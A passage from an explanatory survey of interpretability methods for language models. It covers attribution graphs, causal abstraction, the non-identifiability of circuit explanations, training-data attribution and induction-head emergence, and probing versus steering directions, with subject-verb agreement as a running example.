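3. *Correct it for one prompt.* Add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as fixed error terms, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt. The result is the local replacement model.
4. *Compute the connections.* With those parts frozen, a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms:

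   *contribution = activation of the source × weight from source to target*

5. *Prune the graph.* The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. *Test the graph* by changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In a graph for "The keys to the cabinet", a "plural noun" feature at "keys" might have an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "plural verb next" feature at "cabinet", so it would contribute 1.5 to that feature's input. If the only other contribution were −0.4 from a "singular noun" feature at "cabinet", the total input would be 1.1.

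Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method takes as given. For the same reason, a graph for agreement could show a plural signal moving from "keys" to the last word without explaining why a head attended to "keys" and not "cabinet".

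The local replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original because it adds the reconstruction error back in, which preserves the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains. The matching output is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Without the error correction, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, though these were fairly demanding because they excluded cases where the original was more than 80% confident. Changing features in the original model gives better evidence, and the effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

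*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* demonstrates one way a graph can be wrong. In a small Boolean model whose true circuit the researchers knew, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the behaviour but turned a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. The usual penalty for active features can encourage this. With agreement, a similar error might make a signal that passed from "keys" to "cabinet" and then to the verb appear in the graph as separate direct effects of "keys". The researchers also found preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where single-layer transcoders sometimes gave a very different circuit from cross-layer ones for the same behaviour.

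Other groups can now look for such disagreements. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs, and that one open library supports models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Causal abstraction

A researcher can also start with a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give this approach a formal basis. They treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, and ask whether the algorithm is an accurate simplification of the network. For agreement, the algorithm could have one intermediate variable, *N*, the number of the subject:

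*subject → N → verb*

The researcher then proposes an alignment, which specifies the part of the network that holds *N* and the activations that count as "singular" or "plural". Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to three simplifications: ignoring some parts of the network, grouping others into one variable, and treating different activations as the same value. Here the researcher might ignore everything except the layer 13 head's output at the last word, treat the 256 numbers it reads out as a single variable, and sort that variable's values into singular and plural.

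An interchange intervention tests the alignment. It takes a variable's value from a run on one input (the source) and puts it into a run on another (the base), in both the algorithm and the network. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. The first two numbers sum to 3 for the input 1, 2 and 3, and to 9 for the input 4, 5 and 6. Putting the 9 into the first run should change the answer from 6 to 12. If copying the matching activations also makes the network output 12, that supports the alignment.

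In the running example, the base is "The key to the cabinet" and the source is "The keys to the cabinet". In the algorithm, *N* is singular for the base, so the verb is "is". Replacing *N* with its value from the source makes *N* plural and the verb "are". The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the head's output at "cabinet" from the source run into the base run, then checks whether the network now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is".

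On average, Pythia-1b does switch to the other form. In Yao and colleagues' results for this head, the preference goes from 3.48 in favour of the original form to 1.25 in favour of the other, which makes the other form about 3.5 times as probable.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Researchers can't calculate this score from an average preference, which doesn't show how many individual pairs switched. The score also depends on which swaps they include. The table shows the predictions of three algorithms, which define *N* as the number of the subject, of the first noun, or of the noun nearest the verb. The base is always "The key to the cabinet".

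| Source of the swapped value | *N* = subject | *N* = first noun | *N* = nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | is | are |
| Near the cabinets the key | is | are | is |

If the network gives "are", "is" and "is", the subject algorithm scores 100%, the first-noun algorithm 67% and the nearest-noun algorithm 33%. If the researcher had used only the source "The keys to the cabinet", the subject and first-noun algorithms would both have scored 100%.

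The variable may also lie along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron. Distributed alignment search looks for such directions by learning a rotation of the activations and swapping values along the rotated axes. Yao and colleagues used it to find one direction within the head that accounts for about 71% of the effect of changing the subject noun, slightly more than the whole head does. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

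### Modular addition: the same answers by different algorithms

Agreement has a short rule, but a network could follow it in several ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies small networks trained on modular addition, such as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), and finds that similar networks can use different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each step is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180.

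- The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2.
- The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 420.

The midpoint's position follows from a trigonometric identity. If *α* and *β* are the two angles, its horizontal coordinate is

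*(cos α + cos β) / 2 = cos((α + β) / 2) × cos((α − β) / 2)*

The vertical coordinate has the same second factor, which sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 and 6 the distance is 0.87. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, it is zero, so the midpoint contains no information about the sum. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some midpoints are very close to the centre. A network can compensate by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

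Two networks that always give the right answer can't be told apart by their answers. They can differ in how strongly they favour those answers, because the difference between the two numbers affects the strength of the Pizza signal but not of the Clock signal.

*The Clock and the Pizza* reports sharp transitions between the algorithms as network width and attention strength vary. Many networks also run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some do something more complicated. A researcher who reverse-engineered one network could easily be wrong to assume that the next works the same way.

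Whether these are different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both types of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In one Pizza network that works with 59 numbers, a group of neurons responds at roughly every fourth number. This narrows down the answer, and groups with different spacings narrow it further. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network.

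Both accounts can be correct. The more abstract one describes what the networks have in common, but it doesn't predict that the signal will weaken for nearly opposite numbers in one network but not the other.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Different networks learned different mechanisms for modular addition. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation even for a single network. This is the question of identifiability, applied to mechanisms. They used networks small enough to check every possibility.

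Their main example computes exclusive-or, the function from the earlier attractor example, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies on it:

- *Where-then-what:* find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR.
- *What-then-where:* write down an algorithm, then search for neurons that match its intermediate values under interchange interventions.

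A search that began by looking for circuits found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The search that started from algorithms covered only two of the 56 formulas for exclusive-or that a network of this depth could implement. One formula combines "at least one input is 1" with "the inputs are not both 1". The other combines "only the first input is 1" with "only the second input is 1". They always give the same answer but have different intermediate values. Both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

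Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one matching of an algorithm to neurons.

These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two circuits as different even if one is just the other plus an unnecessary neuron. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so the behaviour places few constraints on an explanation. Training networks on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although adding gates beyond four made no significant further difference. But the searches left out many possibilities, such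 as circuits with few components removed and interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons.

It is harder to say what happens in large models, because nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

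Even if most of the circuits are near-duplicates, the two formulas describe different computations, and both passed the strictest test. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

### Stricter criteria and classes of explanations

One response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest testing each explanation against several criteria and requiring it to account for the parts it leaves out, for example by showing that those parts have no effect on the behaviour.

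Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose judging explanations first by accuracy and then by simplicity. The description of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a tolerance the researcher sets. Among the explanations that meet this requirement, the researcher prefers the shortest. Because the requirement applies to each part as well as the final output, it would exclude an explanation that gives the right answers by the wrong steps.

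This makes the choice between explanations less arbitrary, but more than one may remain, since two accounts can be equally short. Length also depends on which concepts the reader already has. A linguist will understand the phrase "the number of the subject's head noun", while someone else might need a paragraph of explanation. Gauderis and colleagues accept that this part of the measure is subjective, and their proposal is so far theoretical.

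They also warn against searching for alignments too freely. According to work by Sutter and colleagues that they cite, a researcher who allows any mapping between activations and variables can align any algorithm with any network, because the mapping itself can do the computation. Distributed alignment search avoids this by restricting the search to linear directions, but it must then assume that the network represents its variables linearly.

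The other response is to accept that several explanations may be equally good. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Two accounts of agreement that predict the same verb for every sentence would likewise be equally useful for forecasting a model's mistakes. If they involved different neurons, they would not be equally useful for editing the model, but editing those neurons would be a way to test them.

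Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use this idea to test whether two models share an explanation, without having to specify that explanation. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They measure how closely a linear transformation can map one model's activations onto another's. If a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model, the two count as equivalent. The test's score runs from 0 to 1.

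They first tried it on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers by hand to carry out six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and made 100 versions of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detected a broad similarity between algorithms that differ in detail.

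On indirect object identification, scores between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8b, which takes far more resources to analyse. For this task, however, they made the variants using circuits that other researchers had found. If those circuits left out an important component, some variants may not have shared the original model's algorithm.

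## How did training produce it?

Knowing every step from "keys" to "are" explains how a finished network chooses the verb, but not how it came to have those steps, which is the origin question. This question is easy to confuse with others that begin with "why".

### Three senses of "why"

Why does a model prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet"? There are at least three kinds of answer:

- *The input:* the subject is plural. A researcher can test this by changing "keys" to "key".
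- *The training:* the training text contained many plural subjects followed by plural verbs. Testing this means changing the training.
- *The benefit:* English verbs agree with their subjects, so choosing "are" makes the model's predictions better. Marr's why-question is of this kind.

The origin question is about how training produced a behavior. Its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. For example, a model that matches its verb to the nearest noun may write "The keys to the cabinet is". The word "cabinet" in the input causes the error, and the habit has no benefit in this sentence. The model may have learned it because the subject and the nearest noun usually have the same number, so matching the verb to either one worked most of the time during training.

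### What the finished network leaves open

Suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the average of the training numbers. Training on 2 and 4 gives a weight of 3, and so does training on 3 and 3. The two finished models are identical, so studying them can't reveal which data produced which. Yet the question of how training produced the weight has a different answer for each model. Removing the 4 from the first model's data would have made its weight 2, whereas removing one 3 from the second model's data would have left its weight at 3.

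*Machine Unlearning* (2019) likewise points out that two real models trained on different datasets can have the same parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes "forging", in which someone replaces data points in a training record with points from another dataset and the record remains valid. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls two datasets forgeable if both could feasibly produce the same parameters, allowing a small error at each step.

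*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that suitable substitutes for the training data are extremely rare in realistic data, so a large network's weights may in practice considerably narrow down what it was trained on. But even a complete list of the training data would not answer the origin question, because it would not show what training would have produced if some of that data had been left out.

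### Removing data and retraining

Let *D* be the training data, *S* some part of it, and *f* a measure of the trained model's output, such as its average preference for the correct verb. The effect of *S* is

*f(trained on D) − f(trained on D without S)*

If *S* is every sentence with an attractor, a researcher would remove those sentences from the training data, retrain Pythia-1b from scratch, and compare the new model's preferences with the original's.

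Each choice of *S* needs another full training run, so testing every example separately takes one run per example. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over combinations of the others, would take 2ⁿ runs for *n* examples, or over a million runs for 20 examples.

Retraining also gives a different model each time, because the order of the data and often the starting weights are random. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 training runs per half. For a small image classifier, the variance due to randomness in training was typically 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the ratio was 0.39.

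The counterfactual has two versions. One averages over many retrainings and describes how the data affects models trained this way. The other keeps the starting weights and data order fixed and describes how the data affected one particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls the second version single-model attribution, and it is closer to what people usually mean when they ask why a model behaves as it does.

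Developers can sometimes test the effect of one large group of training text by training models without it. Barez and colleagues describe a project, Deep Ignorance, in which researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining. It starts from a tiny change in how much the example counts. Let *L* be the average loss (prediction error) over *n* training examples, and let *θ₀* be the weights that minimise it. The derivation that Barez and colleagues give goes roughly as follows:

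1. At the minimum, the gradient (slope) of the loss is zero: *∇L(θ₀) = 0*.
2. Give one example *z*, with loss *ℓ*, a small extra weight *ε*. At the new minimum *θ₁*, the new total gradient is zero:

   *∇L(θ₁) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ₁) = 0*

3. Since the weights have barely moved, replace the first term with *H(θ₁ − θ₀)*. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Replace *∇ℓ(z, θ₁)* with *g*, the example's gradient at the old weights.
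4. Solve for the change in the weights:

   *θ₁ − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g*

5. Multiply by the gradient of the output measure *f* to get the change in the output:

   *change in f ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹g*

Removing one of *n* equally weighted examples corresponds to *ε = −1/n*, so the predicted change is *(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹g*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has one weight *θ*, which is also its preference for "are" after a plural subject. It has three training sentences, and the loss on each is *½(θ − y)²*, with *y* equal to 2, 3 and 7. Training sets *θ* to the average, 4. For this loss *H* is 1, and the gradient of the third sentence is 4 − 7 = −3. The output is *θ* itself, so *∇f* is 1. The predicted effect of removing the third sentence is

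*(1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1*

This would lower the preference from 4 to 3, but retraining on the other two sentences actually lowers it to 2.5. The estimate is poor because the removed sentence was a third of the data. With 1,000 sentences and the same gradient, the estimate would be within about 0.1% of the actual change.

The assumptions behind the derivation don't hold for language models, because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum and *H* may have no inverse. A common fix is to replace *H* with a similar matrix that always has an inverse. Barez and colleagues explain that the score then estimates how the weights would shift if they and the model's predictions had to stay close to the originals. The score can estimate that shift accurately and still be wrong about the effect of retraining from scratch, which has no such restriction.

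The size of *H* is another obstacle. For a model with 70 million weights, it has nearly 5 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer that turns 512 numbers into 2,048, the two smaller matrices have about 4.5 million entries in total, compared with 1.1 trillion for the full matrix.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids these approximations by working backwards through every step of a training run to compute exactly how the output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. Predicting the effect of removing an example still requires extrapolating from that tiny change. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to such changes, and each output studied takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched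 Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for many outputs by measuring well-chosen combinations of them in each pass.

### What other attribution methods estimate

Attribution methods are often presented as rival ways of finding "the responsible data", but they estimate different things.

| Method | What it uses | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Many models trained on random subsets of the data | The average effect of including each example |
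| TRAK | Gradients from a few trained models | The same effect, treating the network as linear near its trained weights |
| EK-FAC | Gradients and an approximate *H* at the final weights | The effect of slightly reweighting an example, staying near those weights |
| MAGIC | Every step of one training run | The effect of slightly reweighting an example in that run |
| TracIn | Gradients at several points in one training run | How much training on an example lowered the loss on the test text at those points |
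| OLMoTrace | A search of the training text | Whether parts of the output occur in the training data word for word |

Datamodels fit a linear regression across many models, predicting each model's output from the set of examples it was trained on. TRAK aims for similar results with far fewer models by compressing each gradient into a shorter vector.

TracIn uses the update rule for a single training step to estimate how much training on an example changed the test loss. With learning rate *η*, a step on an example with gradient *g* changes the weights by *−ηg*, so it changes the test loss by about *−η ∇ℓ(test) · g*. For example, if the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 2), their dot product is 5 and the loss falls by about 0.5. TracIn adds up these estimates over checkpoints saved during training. An example gets credit for an improvement even if later examples would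 have produced the same improvement without it, so the score does not estimate the effect of removing the example.

OLMoTrace can search trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's output, but the matching text didn't necessarily influence that output. It might find "on the table" in thousands of documents, none of which affected the verb. Sentences that helped the model learn agreement may share no words with the running example. Gradient-based methods don't depend on shared wording. In an example from Barez and colleagues, one such method picked out English–Chinese text about a singer's career for a request to translate a passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The model might also have produced the same output without having seen the matching text. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that models trained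 without certain data can still reproduce the information in it, because they generalise from the rest.

### How well attribution predicts retraining

The usual test of a data attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its training data, predict each retrained model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A result of 1 means the predictions put the models in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relationship.

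Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on Wikipedia text and compared four methods on 50 test passages. The methods included SOURCE, which approximates the training run by dividing it into a few segments, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients to handle very large datasets. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) used 100 retrained copies of Pythia-14M to test a method that avoids computing *H*.

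| Study | Model | Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | MAGIC | 0.983 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | SOURCE | 0.387 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | TrackStar | 0.184 |
| Vary and colleagues | GPT-2 | EK-FAC, averaged over ten models | 0.464 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions* | Pythia-14M | Bayesian influence function | 0.11 |

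The two EK-FAC figures are not directly comparable. Vary and colleagues averaged the scores from ten models and the outputs of five retrainings per subset, which reduces the noise that pulls the correlation towards zero. The 0.11 was the best result from a wide search over settings.

The figure for Gemma-2B comes from removing a random 1% of the data, and MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more. The older methods did no better than guessing in that experiment. Across their experiments, predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were also the wrong order of magnitude, an error that rank correlation does not measure.

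A method with a modest correlation may still find influential data, so some researchers remove the data it ranks highest and retrain. Quirke and colleagues did this with MAGIC for a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

All the language-model results in the table come from fine-tuning, whereas a language model learns agreement during pretraining. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed scores for much larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, on four GPUs. Retraining models of that size hundreds of times to check the scores is not practical.

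### Dating a structure with checkpoints

Researchers can also study how a structure arose by tracking it through training. Developers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A researcher chooses a measure of the structure, computes it at each checkpoint and looks for the point where it rises.

The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Zorbin keys" and later "Zorbin" again, an induction head makes "keys" more likely. The induction head relies on an earlier head, the previous-token head, which gives each position information about the token before it. At the second "Zorbin", the induction head attends to the position after the first "Zorbin" and copies "keys" from there. Researchers score a head by how strongly it attends this way on repeated text.

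Olsson and colleagues (2022, cited in Barez et al.) found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in their models. In the same period, the training loss has a small bump and the models get much better at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. One measure of this ability is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than near the start of the text.

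A change during training can be dated only as precisely as the spacing of the checkpoints allows. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports training a new Pythia-14M and saving it every 100 steps, because Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow the change. The new run used the same data in a different order, so it produced a different model from the original. According to work cited by Barez and colleagues, abilities generally emerge at similar stages across runs, but some runs differ substantially.

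Knowing when a mechanism formed during training can also reveal causes other than particular examples. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation based on the number and length of texts in each training step predicts when induction heads form, whatever the size of the model. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of words repeat in the data and on how reliably the first word of a pair predicts the second.

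### From timing to cause

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but that doesn't show that one produces the other. Both might result from some third change in the network. Ablating the heads in the finished model shows only that in-context learning depends on them now. To find out whether one development caused another, a researcher has to speed up, delay or prevent the first during training and see what happens to the second.

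Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture with a "smeared key" modification, which built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation so that one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the ability to form induction heads matters for in-context learning, although the modification could also have helped the models in other ways.

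In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed the training data instead. They adapted the influence function to estimate which examples affect an induction head, replacing the output measure *f* with a score for the head and using only the gradients of the head's own weights. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. Deleting the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random examples had almost no effect. In-context learning increased or decreased along with the heads.

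The influential examples were full of repetition, such as XML tags, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg", as expected for a head that continues repeated sequences. But repetitive text could also improve in-context learning without acting through the heads, which weakens the inference that the heads are responsible for it. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. The smeared-key experiment does not have this weakness because it did not change the data.

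Interventions can also show that something is not a cause. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 quantities to describe the training of a small model. The induction head still emerged, slightly faster than before, when only three of them could change, so it did not require changes in the other 16. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that Wang and Murfet could speed up, delay or prevent induction in another small model by changing how much particular tokens counted in training.

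### Behaviours that rest on many examples

In Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments, models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the researchers deleted or duplicated the influential examples, so those examples changed how quickly the induction heads formed more than whether they did. The heads still developed when 95% of examples in the critical period had no effect on the weights. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them into that period. The sudden change seems to come from gradual accumulation rather than from a few special documents, such as the XML files.

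Attribution to single examples can fail completely when examples can replace one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with four groups of data, where a behaviour appears only if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. For example, groups 1 and 2 might each teach a model which nouns are plural, while groups 3 and 4 each teach it that verbs agree with subjects.

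| Removed | Does the behaviour appear? | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | Yes | 0 |
| Groups 1 and 3 | Yes | 0 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | No | −1 |

Removing any one group has zero effect, as with either of the two redundant attention heads in the earlier example. Adding up these effects predicts that removing groups 1 and 2 together also changes nothing. Giving each group an equal share of the credit doesn't help, because the sum is then the same for groups 1 and 3 as for groups 1 and 2. Most attribution methods add up scores in this way.

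Removing data can also change the effect of the data that remains. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the personal information still in the data.

The documents that taught a model a fact are harder to identify when many documents repeat that fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They measured recall, the share of a fact's *N* documents that an attribution method ranked among its top *N*. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

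The usual methods failed partly because they averaged scores over all the tokens in a document, although only a few tokens stated the fact. Using a different loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens brought several methods, including EK-FAC, close to perfect recall on this task. On a separate benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. The largest removal reduced accuracy by 46% with their changes and 30% without them.

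These results support claims about groups of documents. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may change nothing, even if a method correctly finds all 50. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

Agreement is an extreme case, because nearly every English document contains examples of it. Removing one sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" from Pythia-1b's training data would probably have no measurable effect. Asking about a whole kind of sentence is more useful, as in the earlier example of removing every sentence with an attractor. The researcher should also compare the retrained model with one trained after removing the same number of equally long sentences without attractors. Otherwise, any change in behavior might come from having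 less text or fewer long sentences.

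## Can the kinds of question be measured apart?

The five questions are defined differently, but their answers might still be correlated in practice. If every direction that a probe could read also changed the output by a matching amount, researchers could run only the easier test. Several studies from 2026 checked whether presence and use are correlated by measuring both on the same layers, directions or features.

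### Single and double dissociation

A patient with a brain injury might understand speech but be unable to produce it. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It doesn't show that understanding and speaking depend on different parts of the brain, because speaking may just be harder, so that any damage affects it first. Finding a second patient who speaks fluently but understands little rules out that explanation, and the two cases together are called a double dissociation.

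In a network, a researcher can compare directions instead of patients. Suppose two directions at "cabinet" get these invented scores:

| Direction | Separates singular from plural subjects (AUROC) | Shift towards "are" when added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.0 |

Direction A alone would be a single dissociation, which might only mean that the steering test is less sensitive than the probe. But direction B separates the subjects less well than A, and steering along it changes the verb more, so neither measure is just a weaker version of the other.

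A comparison like this needs a baseline for each measure. The baseline could be a probe's score on shuffled labels or on an untrained network, or the effect of steering with a random direction. The texts, token position and steering strength should also match, because a difference in any of them could produce a dissociation by itself. The scores need margins of error too, since two nearly flat curves can peak in different places by chance.

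If "information" is meant in the strict sense, activations can carry the subject's number without the network using it, but a network can't use information that its activations don't carry. Decodability and the effect of an intervention, however, can each occur without the other. An effect without decodability is the less familiar case, as in the image models where probes recovered little about the count although patching changed the answer.

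### The best directions for detecting and for steering

A common way to steer a model towards plural verbs is to add the mean difference, Δμ, which is the average activation for plural subjects minus the average for singular ones. A good probe also takes into account how much the activations vary within each group. If the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix *Σ*, the best linear probe is

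*w = Σ⁻¹Δμ*

For example, suppose the plural average is higher by 1 on each of two coordinates. The first coordinate also responds to the noun's meaning, so its variance within each group is 4, while the second's is 0.25. The mean difference is (1, 1), but the best probe is (0.25, 4), which gives the second coordinate 16 times as much weight. The probe's AUROC is 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the mean difference. Yet turning a typical singular activation into a typical plural one requires raising both coordinates by 1, and later layers may respond to either coordinate.

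Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two:

*w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ*

A small *λ* gives a direction close to the probe, and a large one gives a direction close to the mean difference. The experiments used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two concepts. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true answers from false ones, and steering had to raise the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, the probe classified reviews, and steering had to make positive words more likely after "Overall, the experience was". The comparison between directions held side effects equal, measured by how much each intervention changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

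The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the order reversed in steering, where a direction at or near the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. This is the same crossed pattern as with directions A and B.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did. They counted every direction that scored within one standard error of the top score as one of the best, and by that rule the two sets overlapped in four of the 59 cases. The only exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference barely steered.

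The sentiment results depended on whether probing and steering used the same text. In the main experiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same text, a direction near the probing end of the range fell from 76–100% of the mean difference's effect to 22–54%. The mismatch hid a separation between probing and steering here, but it could create one in another experiment.

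The separation was smaller for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" so that they would decline to answer questions they tended to get wrong. When the models' wrong answers were inconsistent, the probe's direction raised the rate of declining by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 30 and 18 for the mean difference. The gap was large only in Llama, where the probe's direction raised the rate by 32 points and the mean difference raised it by 44.

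The two kinds of direction also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used unrelated text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's. Probes transferred through this map kept 81–91% of the receiving model's own above-chance score, while mean differences kept 44–93% of its own steering effect. The mean difference lost more in 11 of 12 pairs, but all 12 pairs come from the same three models, and nine were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance.

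### The best layers for each

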